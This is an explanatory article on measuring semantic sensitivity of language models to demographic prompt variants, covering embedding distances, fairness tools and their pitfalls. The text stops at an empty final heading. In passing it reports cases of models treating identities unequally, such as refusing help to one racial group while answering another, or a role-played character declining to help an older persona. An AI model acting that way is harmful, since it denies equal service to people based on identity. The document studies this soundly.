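# Measuring Semantic Sensitivity to Demographic Prompt Variants in Language Models

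## What is compared when only the identity in a prompt changes

Researchers often test whether a language model treats people differently by sending it the same request under two identities and comparing the responses. For example, one version might read, "I am a 35-year-old woman with an offer to become a marketing manager. What should I negotiate?" The other replaces "woman" with "man" and is otherwise identical. The two versions are called prompt variants, and the word that differs is the identity cue. Semantic sensitivity is how much the meaning of the model's responses changes between variants.

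The design comes from the social sciences. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent thousands of fictitious job applications. The callback rate was 50 percent higher for applications with names such as Emily and Greg than for those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites that experiment as a forerunner of its own tests at OpenAI, which vary the name that ChatGPT has stored for a user.

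Advice is harder to compare than callbacks because it comes as prose. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 6,000 open-ended requests much like the one above, covering two ages and three occupations. To compare the responses, they extracted 139,151 mentions of employment terms and sorted them into a taxonomy, partly by hand. Standard terms such as health benefits came up about equally often for women and men, but 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. Few users would notice anything wrong, since both are sensible things to negotiate and users don't see the advice that an otherwise identical person received. A taxonomy of employment terms can't be used to compare answers about a rash or a lease, so researchers also want a measure of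 difference in meaning that works on any text.

### Why one prompt has many responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top-scoring tokens. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) applies the formula to four possible actions of a customer-support agent, treated as candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table replaces these actions with four words from the career example, as continuations of "The first thing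 to negotiate is your". The last column adds the chance that two independent draws produce different words, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

| Temperature | salary | schedule | title | leave | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.53 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.68 |

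At a temperature of 1, two people who send the same prompt have a better than even chance of reading a different first priority. That word also becomes part of the context for the next one, so the two responses can drift further apart. Every prompt therefore has a response distribution, which gives a probability for each text that the model might produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of only 20 tokens, so researchers can't write the distribution out in full and can only draw responses from it.

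Setting the temperature to 0 makes responses more repeatable, but it can misrepresent how much the probabilities differ between the two users. The formula would require division by zero, so software usually just picks the top-scoring token every time. Responses can still vary, because small numerical differences on the provider's servers can alter the probabilities. Suppose that "salary" has a probability of 0.95 for the man and 0.55 for the woman, and that "schedule" takes the rest. At temperature 0 both users read "salary", which hides the large difference. If the probabilities of "salary" were 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the two users would read different words even though the probabilities were almost the same.

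The option to set the temperature is disappearing. A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, includes an error message stating that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

Comparing one response with one other is nearly worthless. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that each response is a single random draw, so any difference between two of them could be due to chance. Eloundou and colleagues report two results that a single pair of responses could not have revealed. They asked ChatGPT for five projects in "ECE", an abbreviation with one meaning in education and another in engineering, and it sometimes suggested education projects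 and sometimes engineering projects. The proportions shifted with the user's name, but when they changed "5" to "some", both names got the same distribution.

### Whose identity the prompt conveys

In the career example, the identity cue describes the user. It can be a statement in the message or a name the chatbot has stored from an earlier conversation. Eloundou and colleagues use the term "first-person fairness" for fairness toward this user, and contrast it with fairness toward people a system ranks or screens, such as loan applicants.

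The cue can also describe someone other than the user. A career coach might write, "My client Maria has an offer to become a marketing manager. What should she negotiate?" *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt cast the model as an expert career advisor and listed a job-seeker's gender, age, education and nationality. The researchers submitted 24 profiles three times each. Gender had no significant effect on the job titles the model suggested (p = 0.27) or on the job categories (p = 0.38), but it did affect the adjectives the model chose for the candidate (p = 0.002). With only 72 responses, the test could have missed modest differences in job titles or categories.

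A single prompt can identify both the user and the person the user is asking about. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user named Lakisha asks for a reference letter for Emily. A researcher who varies one of these names has to hold the other fixed.

Finally, the researcher can tell the model to adopt an identity: "Answer as a 35-year-old woman would." Researchers use such persona prompts to simulate the views of social groups, as Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the field in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. A model that gave the same response under every persona would have failed at this task, so a high sensitivity score that would be worrying in a study of advice to users may be a good sign in a simulation. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different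 Results*, instead use "persona" for attributes of the user, so readers have to check whose identity a study varied.

### Two identities, or one identity and none

A researcher can compare the woman's variant with the man's, or compare each with a prompt that states no gender. These comparisons measure different effects. Suppose the model recommends asking for $120,000 when the prompt states no gender, $124,000 for the woman and $125,000 for the man. Most of the increase comes from stating any gender, and the difference between the genders is $1,000. Someone who tested only the woman's variant against the neutral prompt would report an effect of $4,000 and might wrongly attribute it to her being a woman.

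Tonneau and colleagues found that how a prompt conveyed the user's identity shaped the pattern of shifts in responses more than which identity it conveyed. They used 14.8 million prompts that asked for health, legal or salary advice and conveyed identity by name, dialect, earlier dialogue or explicit statement. For each prompt, they computed how far the response moved from its baseline without an identity cue. The shifts for Black users and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same kind of cue, while the shifts for the same group under different kinds of cue correlated at only about 0.66.

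However, a correlation of 0.98 does not rule out a gap between the groups. Adding $5,000 to every White user's salary recommendation would not change the correlation. When Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups directly, the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, varied from cue to cue.

When the responses are salaries, we can find the difference between two identities by subtracting one shift from the other. This doesn't work for free text. If the responses to two variants are each ten units from the baseline, they may coincide, or they may be twenty units apart on opposite sides of it, so we have to measure the difference between the two identities directly.

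### A distance between two distributions

Rauba and colleagues define the sensitivity of a system to a change in its input as a discrepancy, never negative, between the distribution of outputs before the change and the distribution after it. For prompt variants A and B with response distributions $P_A$ and $P_B$, this gives

$$\text{sensitivity} = d(P_A, P_B)$$

The choice of $d$ makes the measure semantic. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" make the same recommendation, so $d$ should treat them as the same even though a model may give them quite different probabilities. In practice, Rauba and colleagues sample multiple responses from each distribution and score pairs of them for similarity of meaning.

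Bouchard (2024), in *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness*, sets out a different requirement. It starts from a counterfactual input pair, which is two prompts that are identical except that one mentions one group and the other mentions another. Let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be responses to the two prompts and let $v$ score the difference between them. The model satisfies "counterfactual invariance" if the expected difference stays within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

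$$\mathbb{E}[v(Y_A, Y_B)] \le \epsilon$$

This is easy to compute, but sampling noise, the variation among responses to an unchanged prompt, affects it. Let $v$ be 0 when two responses put the same term first and 1 otherwise. Suppose that under both variants the model puts salary first with probability 0.5, flexible hours with 0.4 and equity with 0.1. The distributions are identical, so the sensitivity is zero, but the expected value of $v$ is 1 − (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.58.

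If the man's probabilities for "flexible hours" and "equity" are swapped, he becomes four times as likely as the woman to read "equity" first and a quarter as likely to read "flexible hours" first, but the expected value of $v$ rises only to 1 − (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.67. Collecting more pairs makes the estimates of both values more precise but does not move the 0.58 closer to zero. A tolerance that separates the two cases has to lie between 0.58 and 0.67, and it would have to be different for a prompt with more varied responses.

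*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to pairwise invariance. It instead takes two groups of responses and compares the similarity between the groups with the similarity within each group.

### Why older scores miss differences in advice

The comparison of whole distributions goes back at least to Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They had GPT-2, an early language model, continue a sentence that began by introducing a friend as a baker or as an accountant. They generated 1,000 continuations for each occupation and used a sentiment classifier to score how positive each one was, from 0 to 1. The continuations about the baker were more positive. To express the gap as one number they used the Wasserstein-1 distance:

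$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left| P(S_A > \tau) - P(S_B > \tau) \right| d\tau$$

The distance is the average, over all thresholds $\tau$, of the difference between the two variants' shares of continuations that score above $\tau$. For baker and accountant it was 0.13. A model counts as fair for sentiment if the distance stays below a chosen limit for every such pair. The distance is zero when the distributions are identical, unlike the expected difference between paired responses, so the 2019 method was already sound in that respect.

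The comparison is limited by what the score measures. Sentiment scores measure how positive a text is, and career advice is positive for nearly everyone. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where ChatGPT wrote recommendation letters that called Kelly "warm and amiable" and Joseph a "natural leader and role model". Both descriptions are favourable, so a sentiment score would hardly separate them. A toxicity score, which rates offensive language, would separate them even less, because neither letter contains any.

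Measures of shared words also fail, because they can score two texts that differ in meaning higher than two that mean the same. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, divides its length by the length of each text, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. The two sentences about radiation therapy have five words each and share a sequence of three, so they score 0.6 although they mean the same. "Ask for more equity first" and "Ask for more leave first" score 0.8 although the advice differs. Differences in pronouns also lower the score. Bouchard gives the pair "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work", which scores 5/7, or 0.71. Masking the pronouns raises the score to 1.

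Xu and colleagues tested how well such scores tell groups of responses apart. For 82 questions, they generated sets of ten responses, some for the same kind of person and some for different kinds, and checked how often each measure classified a pair of sets correctly. Toxicity was correct at a rate of 0.51 and sentiment consistency at 0.50. ROUGE-L reached 0.65, and BLEU, which counts shared runs of up to four words, reached 0.67, compared with 0.65 for a cosine score on embeddings and 0.70 for their own method. The test may overstate how well word counts work, though. In one case the woman was a recent graduate and the man was middle-aged with over ten years of experience, so the responses would be expected to differ in vocabulary as well as in substance. Comparing two users who differ only in gender would be a harder test.

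### The steps in order

For the career example, with ten responses to each variant, a measurement runs as follows.

1. Write the two prompt variants so that they differ only in the identity cue, and decide whether to add one that states no identity.
2. Send each variant ten times, always in a new conversation and with the same model and settings.
3. Score every pair of responses for difference in meaning, for instance by turning each response into an embedding (a vector of numbers) and measuring the distance between the vectors.
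4. Average the 100 distances between a response to the woman and a response to the man. This is the between-variant distance. Then average the 45 distances among the woman's responses, and separately the 45 among the man's, to get the two within-variant distances.
5. Subtract the average of the two within-variant distances from the between-variant distance. What remains is the excess distance.
6. Run a permutation test: shuffle the labels "woman" and "man" among the 20 responses many times, and count how often chance alone produces an excess as large.
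7. Repeat the procedure with a paraphrase control, a rewording that keeps the identity and the meaning, to see how much any edit of that size changes the responses.
8. Read the responses and judge whether the difference in meaning is also a difference in treatment.

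## Scoring two responses by the distance between their embeddings

Suppose a model has answered both the woman and the man in the career example, and we want one number for how far the answers differ in meaning. A common method is to turn each answer into a vector of numbers with an encoder, a separate and usually much smaller model, and then measure the angle between the two vectors. The method works on any text and takes little enough compute to run on millions of responses.

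### From a response to an embedding

The encoder first splits the response into tokens. It then computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account, so "leave" gets one vector in "ask for more leave" and another in "leave the company". Finally, it pools the token vectors into a single vector, called the embedding, often by averaging them.

The embeddings in the studies below have 384 or 768 numbers each, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, each word is one token:

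| Response | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average (the embedding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Negotiate your leave" | (3, 0, 3) | (0, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| "Negotiate your equity" | (2, 0, 3) | (0, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |

For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors position by position and adds the products, giving (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 8. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Each length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √9 = 3 for both vectors, so the denominator is 3 × 3 = 9. The cosine is 8/9, or 0.89, and the distance is 0.11. Doubling every number in one vector would double both the numerator and the denominator and leave the distance unchanged, so only direction matters.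 A distance of 0 means that the vectors point the same way, 1 that they are at right angles, and 2 that they point in opposite directions. Some researchers report the cosine itself as a similarity score, in which case higher numbers mean the vectors are more alike.

The angle between two embeddings is related to meaning only because of how developers train the encoder. They give it pairs of related texts, such as paraphrases, and adjust it until the embeddings of each pair point in more similar directions than those of unrelated texts. This works well on average, but an encoder can still give similar embeddings to two texts that offer opposite advice.

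### From one pair to an average

With $Q$ prompts and $n$ responses to each variant, the average distance between variants A and B is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d(a_{qi}, b_{qj})$$

where $a_{qi}$ is the embedding of the $i$-th response to variant A of prompt $q$, and $b_{qj}$ is the same for variant B. This formula compares every response to A with every response to B. A simpler procedure compares the first response to A with the first response to B, the second with the second, and so on. Both procedures have the same expected value, but the full comparison usually gives a steadier estimate from the same responses.

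Averaging over prompts can hide where the differences are. Suppose the distance for one model is 0.10 on 95 prompts and 0.60 on the other five. The average is 0.125, the same as for a model that scores 0.125 on every prompt. Someone who sees only the average can't tell these two models apart or know which five prompts to read.

### LangFair's example score has no reference point

LangFair is an open-source Python package from CVS Health, an American health company. It tests a model on the prompts of a particular application, whereas most earlier tools use a fixed benchmark (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025). The package searches the application's prompts for words that convey gender or race, replaces them with the words for another group, and collects responses to both versions. One of its metrics is the average cosine similarity between the two sets of responses, which Bouchard calls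 "counterfactual cosine similarity".

CVS Health lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose encoder, as the default. The metric takes two lists of responses of equal length and compares the first response in one with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. With the package's default of 25 responses per variant, each prompt therefore contributes 25 of the 625 possible comparisons.

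*Langfair integrations*, from the software company LangChain, includes a worked example that uses Google's Gemini Pro at a temperature of 0.3, with 25 responses per prompt. The similarity between the male and female versions is 0.8318708, a distance of about 0.17. The example doesn't specify the prompts. It also gives no similarity for repeated responses to the same prompt, so the score doesn't show whether swapping the gender had an effect. If repeated responses also had a similarity of 0.83, the swap would have made no measurable difference. If they had a similarity of 0.95, 0.12 of the 0.17 could be attributed to the swap.

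Scores from other examples don't supply the missing reference point, because they depend heavily on the task. In CVS Health's *Semi-Automated Assessment with AutoEval*, a model summarises short dialogues in at most three sentences. Of the 100 prompts, 31 contain gender words, and the responses to their male and female versions have a similarity of 0.88. In CVS Health's *Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, a model responds to 246 unfinished sentences that mention a racial group. The similarities range from 0.48 between responses to the white and Asian versions to 0.56 between responses to the Asian and Hispanic versions. These lower scores don't show that the second model discriminates more, because a summary has to stick to the dialogue, whereas a model can respond to an unfinished sentence in many ways. In one pair, the model completed the sentence with "law enforcement officers" for one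 group and apologised that it couldn't help for the other, which gave a similarity of 0.04. With only one response per version, this difference could be due to chance.

Pronouns and other identity words in the responses can affect the cosine too. LangFair masks these words by default before it computes ROUGE-L and BLEU, but not before it computes the cosine. The race example confirms this, since the default run and a separate run on unmasked responses both give a cosine of 0.522 for the white and Black versions. Someone who wants to exclude echoed pronouns from the cosine score has to mask them first.

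### Tan and Lee: distance from a response with no stated identity

Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, used the same kind of score in a larger study. They had GPT-4o write 100 short scenarios about two people, Alex and Blake, in ten areas of life such as hiring, healthcare, housing and criminal justice. In half, Blake has power over Alex, for example as the supervisor who decides whether Alex may present a project to senior management. In the other half, they have equal standing. The tested model plays Blake and replies to Alex in a few sentences.

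Tan and Lee then added identities to the descriptions, for instance changing "Alex is ambitious" to "Alex is a caucasian who is ambitious". They refer to nine demographic axes but list eight: race, gender identity, age, religion, political stance, disability, nationality and physical appearance. Each axis has three to five identities, and they paired every identity for Alex with every identity for Blake on the same axis. This makes 111 combinations, or the 112 they report if the version with no stated identity is included. They gave each of the 11,200 prompts once, at temperature 0, to five small models that have all since been superseded: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 0.3 7B.

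Tan and Lee used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to convert each response into an embedding of 768 numbers. They then computed the cosine distance between that embedding and the embedding of the response to the same scenario with no stated identity. They averaged these distances over the 100 scenarios to get one value per combination.

#### The "default persona"

Tan and Lee reason that if naming an identity hardly changes the response, that identity may already be the model's default. By this criterion, they find that the default persona is a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, atheist man with centrist views. The evidence is stronger for some traits than for others. An able-bodied Blake gave the smallest distance in all five models, a middle-aged, native-born or atheist Blake in four, and a Caucasian or centrist Blake in three. For gender, a male Blake gave the smallest distance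 in two models and a female Blake in two others, though in all four the closest combination had a male Alex. The combination with the largest distance had a mentally disabled Blake in all five models, and an old, non-binary, Buddhist or conservative Blake in four.

A small distance may also mean that the model ignored the label, since "Blake is an abled person" has little bearing on two sentences of dialogue about a budget. By Tan and Lee's criterion, a model that ignored every label would have every identity as its default. The ranking shows which labels change the text least, but it would take further evidence to show what the model assumes.

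Blake's identity affected the responses more than Alex's did. This is unsurprising, since the model was playing Blake, but it limits what we can learn about users from the study. Alex asks for something and gets an answer, so Alex's identity is more relevant to whether a model treats people differently.

#### The spread across identities

Tan and Lee measure "implicit bias" by taking the standard deviation of the combinations' average distances within each axis, then averaging it over the axes. If an axis had four combinations with average distances of 0.14, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, its standard deviation would be 0.011. The table gives the results, along with the highest and lowest average distances across the axes for each model.

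| Model | Spread, equal standing | Spread, unequal power | Largest axis average | Smallest axis average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.0198 | 0.0231 | 0.190 (religion) | 0.162 (appearance) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0097 | 0.0100 | 0.116 (disability) | 0.096 (race) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.0151 | 0.0214 | 0.200 (disability) | 0.151 (race) |
| Mistral 0.3 | 0.0126 | 0.0136 | 0.146 (religion) | 0.109 (age) |
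| Qwen 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0114 | 0.153 (religion) | 0.132 (race) |

The spreads, from 0.0097 to 0.0231, are small compared with the distances themselves. With GPT-4o mini, adding a pair of identities moved the response by about 0.1 on average, and the choice of identities typically changed that figure by about 0.01. Most of the movement is common to all the identities, and a rerun or a neutral rewording might have produced some of it.

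A low spread is also weak evidence of equal treatment, because responses that are equally far from the baseline can still be far from each other.

The spread was larger under unequal power in four of the five models, by 42 percent in Llama 3.1 but only 3 percent in GPT-4o mini. In Qwen 2 it was 9 percent smaller. Tan and Lee conclude that power imbalances amplify bias. But the two halves of the study use different scenarios, which may differ in other ways that affect how much the responses vary. Tan and Lee acknowledge that they did not strictly control the power dynamics.

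#### Distance and quality

Cosine distance doesn't measure which of two responses is better, so Tan and Lee also had GPT-4o mini compare each response with the baseline response for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It judged every pair in both orders. A win for the response with stated identities counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so an average above 0.5 means that GPT-4o mini tended to rate that response higher than the baseline. Its verdicts on 100 pairs agreed moderately with those of three student volunteers (mean Cohen's kappa 0.447). A kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

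Distance did not reliably predict quality. In Gemma 2, the Buddhist Blake and the migrant-worker Blake moved the responses furthest on their respective axes, but only the responses for the Buddhist Blake also scored better for quality. Physical appearance moved Gemma 2's responses less than any other axis but had the model's lowest average quality score, 0.447. In Mistral 0.3, age had both the smallest average distance and the lowest quality score, 0.451. A researcher who used distance to decide which identities to examine more closely would have put these two axes last.

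Some of the largest distances do reflect a real change in the answer. Gemma 2's highest score with an old Blake and a young Alex was 0.623, in a scenario where Alex asks for feedback on a risky social media post. The baseline Blake offers blunt feedback, while the old Blake begins with "Honey" and tells Alex, "You're better off figuring this out on your own." Tan and Lee draw attention to the patronising word, but the old Blake also declines to help. The score reflects both changes, and separating them requires reading the responses.

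### The election study: distances between every pair of identities

A researcher can also skip the baseline and compare the identities with each other. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They wrote 573 questions about candidates, issues and voting, and sent most of them almost daily from July to November 2024 to 12 models, all since superseded. They sent each question in 22 versions, some of which began with an identity cue such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". They set the temperature to 0 for most of the models and used a system prompt that instructed the models to answer in at most 100 words.

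The score for each pair of versions is the cosine distance between the embeddings of their responses to the same question, from the same model on the same day, averaged over days and questions. The encoder, paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2, represents each response as 384 numbers. The analysis included only versions that differed in identity, because an instruction such as "provide a one-sentence answer" changes the length of the response, which alone could move the embedding.

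Across the six models without internet access that the researchers analysed, the distance between responses to two identity prefixes averaged at least about 0.08. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive and GPT-4 was generally the least. Individual pairs show more than these averages, because averaging over all pairs dilutes a reaction to one identity in proportion to the number of other identities included. For example, GPT-4o's responses were fairly similar across most identities, but those to "I am a Republican" and "I am a Democrat" differed from each other and from all the rest. Its responses to "I am White" were the closest to those with no prefix.

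The 0.08 can't be compared with Tan and Lee's 0.1 to 0.2 because the encoders, tasks and comparisons all differ. Cen and colleagues caution that the magnitude of a cosine distance means little in itself, so they use their own questions about the election process, such as when the election takes place, as a reference point. These have factual answers that should not depend on who asks, so the distances there roughly indicate how much responses vary without good reason. Most models were noticeably more sensitive on questions about candidates and on questions that asked for analysis of the election than on these factual questions. This comparison supports a conclusion better than the average alone, but it is imperfect because an open question leaves more room for variation than a question about a date, whoever is asking.

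These distances can reflect differences in which points a response includes. For example, when asked about the debate over healthcare before 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told both a Democrat and a Republican about the Affordable Care Act, prescription drug prices and pre-existing conditions. It also told the Democrat that "Medicare for All" had gained traction among progressives, and told the Republican about health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. Both answers stop in mid-sentence because the researchers cut off responses after 128 tokens to save money, so the distance also depends on which points the model put first.

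### CAFFE: from a similarity score to a verdict

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that structures fairness tests like software test cases. The tester specifies the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and the lowest similarity that counts as fair. CAFFE then generates pairs of prompts that differ in the social group they mention and compares the model's two responses. The test passes if their similarity reaches the threshold; otherwise, CAFFE records a "fairness bug".

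The prompts come from a list of 1,508 stereotypes, each reduced to a topic and two groups. One pair of prompts asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and of straight men. Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) have since released 120,640 such pairs in *SCOPE*. These prompts ask about a group rather than identify the user as a member of it, and a correct answer may well differ between groups. If the answer about gay men mentioned homophobia and the answer about straight men did not, the difference would count against the model.

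The threshold is 0.7 in the worked example and 0.9 in the experiments. Parziale and colleagues say they chose 0.9 because a higher threshold detects more differences and because fairness researchers commonly accept deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality. The second reason doesn't carry over well to cosine similarity. If a bank approves 80 percent of one group and 70 percent of another, a deviation of 0.1 means ten more refusals per hundred applicants. A cosine of 0.9 has no fixed meaning like this, because the same two responses can score 0.95 with one encoder and 0.8 with another.

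In their own comparison, the failure rate depended heavily on the measure. They scored the responses to 10,858 prompt pairs in three ways: with the cosine between embeddings from BERT, an early encoder; with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older technique that builds vectors based on how often words occur together; and with latent Dirichlet allocation, which describes a text as a mixture of topics. At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-4o mini failed 75 percent of the tests under LSA and at most 6.3 percent under BERT. Llama 2 failed 93 percent and Mistral 7B failed 89 percent under LSA, but each failed fewer than 10 percent under BERT.

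Parziale and colleagues chose LSA because it found the most bugs. But they had no independent record of which responses were unfair, so every failure counted as a detection. By that standard, a measure that gave every pair a score of zero would be the best possible. They acknowledge among their limitations that models can produce "varied yet appropriate responses", and leave the final judgement to the tester. With a failure rate of 75 percent, though, the tester has to review thousands of flagged pairs without knowing which matter.

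Whether a test passes depends just as much on the similarity threshold. In a later experiment on question answering, GPT-4o mini failed 71 percent of the tests at a threshold of 0.9. The median LSA similarity was 0.825, so more than half of the same tests would have passed at the worked example's threshold of 0.7.

### What a fixed threshold assumes

Testers who fix the threshold before they see the responses can't adjust it to get the verdict they want, and they can rerun the same test on new versions of the model. But to treat the verdict as a finding about fairness, they have to assume that a given similarity score means the same thing in every comparison.

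This fails across measures, as the gap between 6 and 75 percent shows, and also across tasks. In CVS Health's examples, the average similarity was 0.88 for summaries and about 0.5 for unfinished sentences. At a threshold of 0.7, the summaries would pass and the unfinished sentences would fail, though the difference could have nothing to do with gender or race.

Even with a single encoder and a single application, sampling noise differs from prompt to prompt, and CAFFE's threshold makes no allowance for it. Consider two invented prompts, one open and one narrow, each in a version for the woman and a version for the man:

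| Prompt | Similarity within each variant | Similarity between variants | Excess distance | Verdict at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What should I negotiate?" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | unfair |
| "How much notice must I give?" | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 | fair |

On the open prompt, the model fails the test even though the responses to the woman differ from the responses to the man exactly as much as they differ from one another. On the narrow prompt, the model passes even though the two people get different answers and nearly all responses to the same person agree. No single threshold corrects both results, because the model would pass on the open prompt only with a threshold of 0.85 or lower and fail on the narrow one only with a threshold above 0.92.

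## Where embedding distance departs from meaning

Embedding distance is useful only if it increases as responses differ more in meaning. But an encoder computes one vector from everything in a response, including names, wording, length and tone. These features can vary with the user's identity even when the advice is the same, and they can also obscure a real difference in the advice.

### When the response repeats the user's name

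Suppose a model gives Emily and Lakisha identical advice and begins every response with the user's name. The embeddings still differ, because the name is part of the text. Subtracting the within-variant distances doesn't remove this effect. The responses to Emily all contain the same name, so it adds nothing to the distances among them, but it adds to every distance between them and the responses to Lakisha. The whole effect remains in the excess distance, which would probably be significant in a permutation test.

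Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, measured how strongly names affect 19 encoders. They start with a ten-word story: "Alejandro gently examined the injured bird. He gave it food." A second describes the same events in other words, with Jelani in place of Alejandro. In a third, Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it. With 18 of the 19 encoders, the first story scored closer to the one in which Alejandro eats the bird than to the one in which Jelani feeds it.

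They then ran two larger tests. For the first, they took movie plot summaries, made 20 versions of each with random names for the people and countries, and averaged the cosine similarity over all 190 pairs. The average would be 1 if names had no effect. For the second, they assembled 50 sets of three paragraphs: an original, a paraphrase with different names, and a paragraph with the original names but a different meaning. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings, with 0.5 being chance.

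| Encoder | Summaries with names swapped (cosine) | Paragraphs as written (AUC) | Paragraphs with names deleted (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (LangFair's default) | 0.706 | 0.056 | 0.845 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (Tan and Lee) | 0.774 | 0.233 | 0.934 |
| paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 (the election study) | 0.742 | 0.129 | 0.895 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 0.779 | 0.114 | 0.980 |
| Google's text-embedding-004 | 0.885 | 0.584 | 0.996 |

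An AUC of 0.056 means that the encoder almost always ranks the pairs the wrong way round. Every encoder reached at least 0.77 when all three paragraphs used the same names, so the encoders do detect differences in meaning, but differences in names had a larger effect on embedding distance.

These figures overstate the effect we would see in advice. The movie summaries mention about eight people and countries in 117 words, whereas a response to a user might repeat one name once or twice. Names and meaning also conflict by design in these paragraphs. The effect should have the same direction in advice, but researchers have to measure its size on their own responses.

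One way to reduce it is to use many names for each identity, as Xu and colleagues do. The names then vary within each variant as well as between variants, so subtracting the within-variant distances cancels part of their effect. Some of the effect remains because names from the same group tend to have more similar embeddings. In a test on book summaries, Manchanda and Shivaswamy found that all-mpnet-base-v2 gave an average similarity of 0.796 with names from all over the world, 0.840 with only French names and 0.816 with only Indian names.

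Tan and Lee avoid the problem by calling their two characters Alex and Blake in every prompt. A response can still repeat the identity, for instance by beginning "As a Buddhist".

### What masking fixes and what it can hide

Manchanda and Shivaswamy propose deleting names before encoding the text. They had a language model remove the names of people, places and organisations, and the last column of the table shows the results. Two texts that differ only in the deleted words then have a similarity of exactly 1.

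The gains were smaller on texts not designed to mislead an encoder. On 608 sentence pairs from a standard paraphrase test, deleting names raised the AUC of all-mpnet-base-v2 from 0.793 to 0.804. On machine-written summaries, the rank correlation between people's quality ratings and each summary's similarity to a human-written one rose for 17 of the 19 encoders and fell for the other two.

Researchers can also replace names with a placeholder such as "CHAR_A" instead of deleting them. In a small comparison on ten sets of paragraphs, deletion did slightly better than placeholders for most encoders, but it can leave broken sentences, such as one that begins "and are two mighty rivers". Manchanda and Shivaswamy warn that the choice of placeholder affects the embedding, though this matters less when both variants contain the same placeholder.

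Their masking instructions need changes before anyone uses them in a fairness test. They keep "he" and "she", so a comparison of responses for women and men would still measure the difference in pronouns. They also remove the names of cities and companies, which may be the substance of the advice. If a model told one user to apply to Google and another to apply to Walmart, masking would remove that difference.

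Even a narrow mask can hide unequal treatment. Suppose the model outputs "Ask about the mentoring programme" for the man and "Ask about the women's mentoring programme" for the woman. Masking "women's" makes the two responses identical, even though the model directed only the woman to a separate programme. Masking pronouns would likewise hide a response that called the woman "he".

It is therefore best to report the score with and without masking. If masking reduces the excess distance from 0.08 to 0.01, the identity words account for most of it. Reading some of the responses will then show whether the model merely repeated those words or used them to say something different.

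### Small changes that reverse the advice

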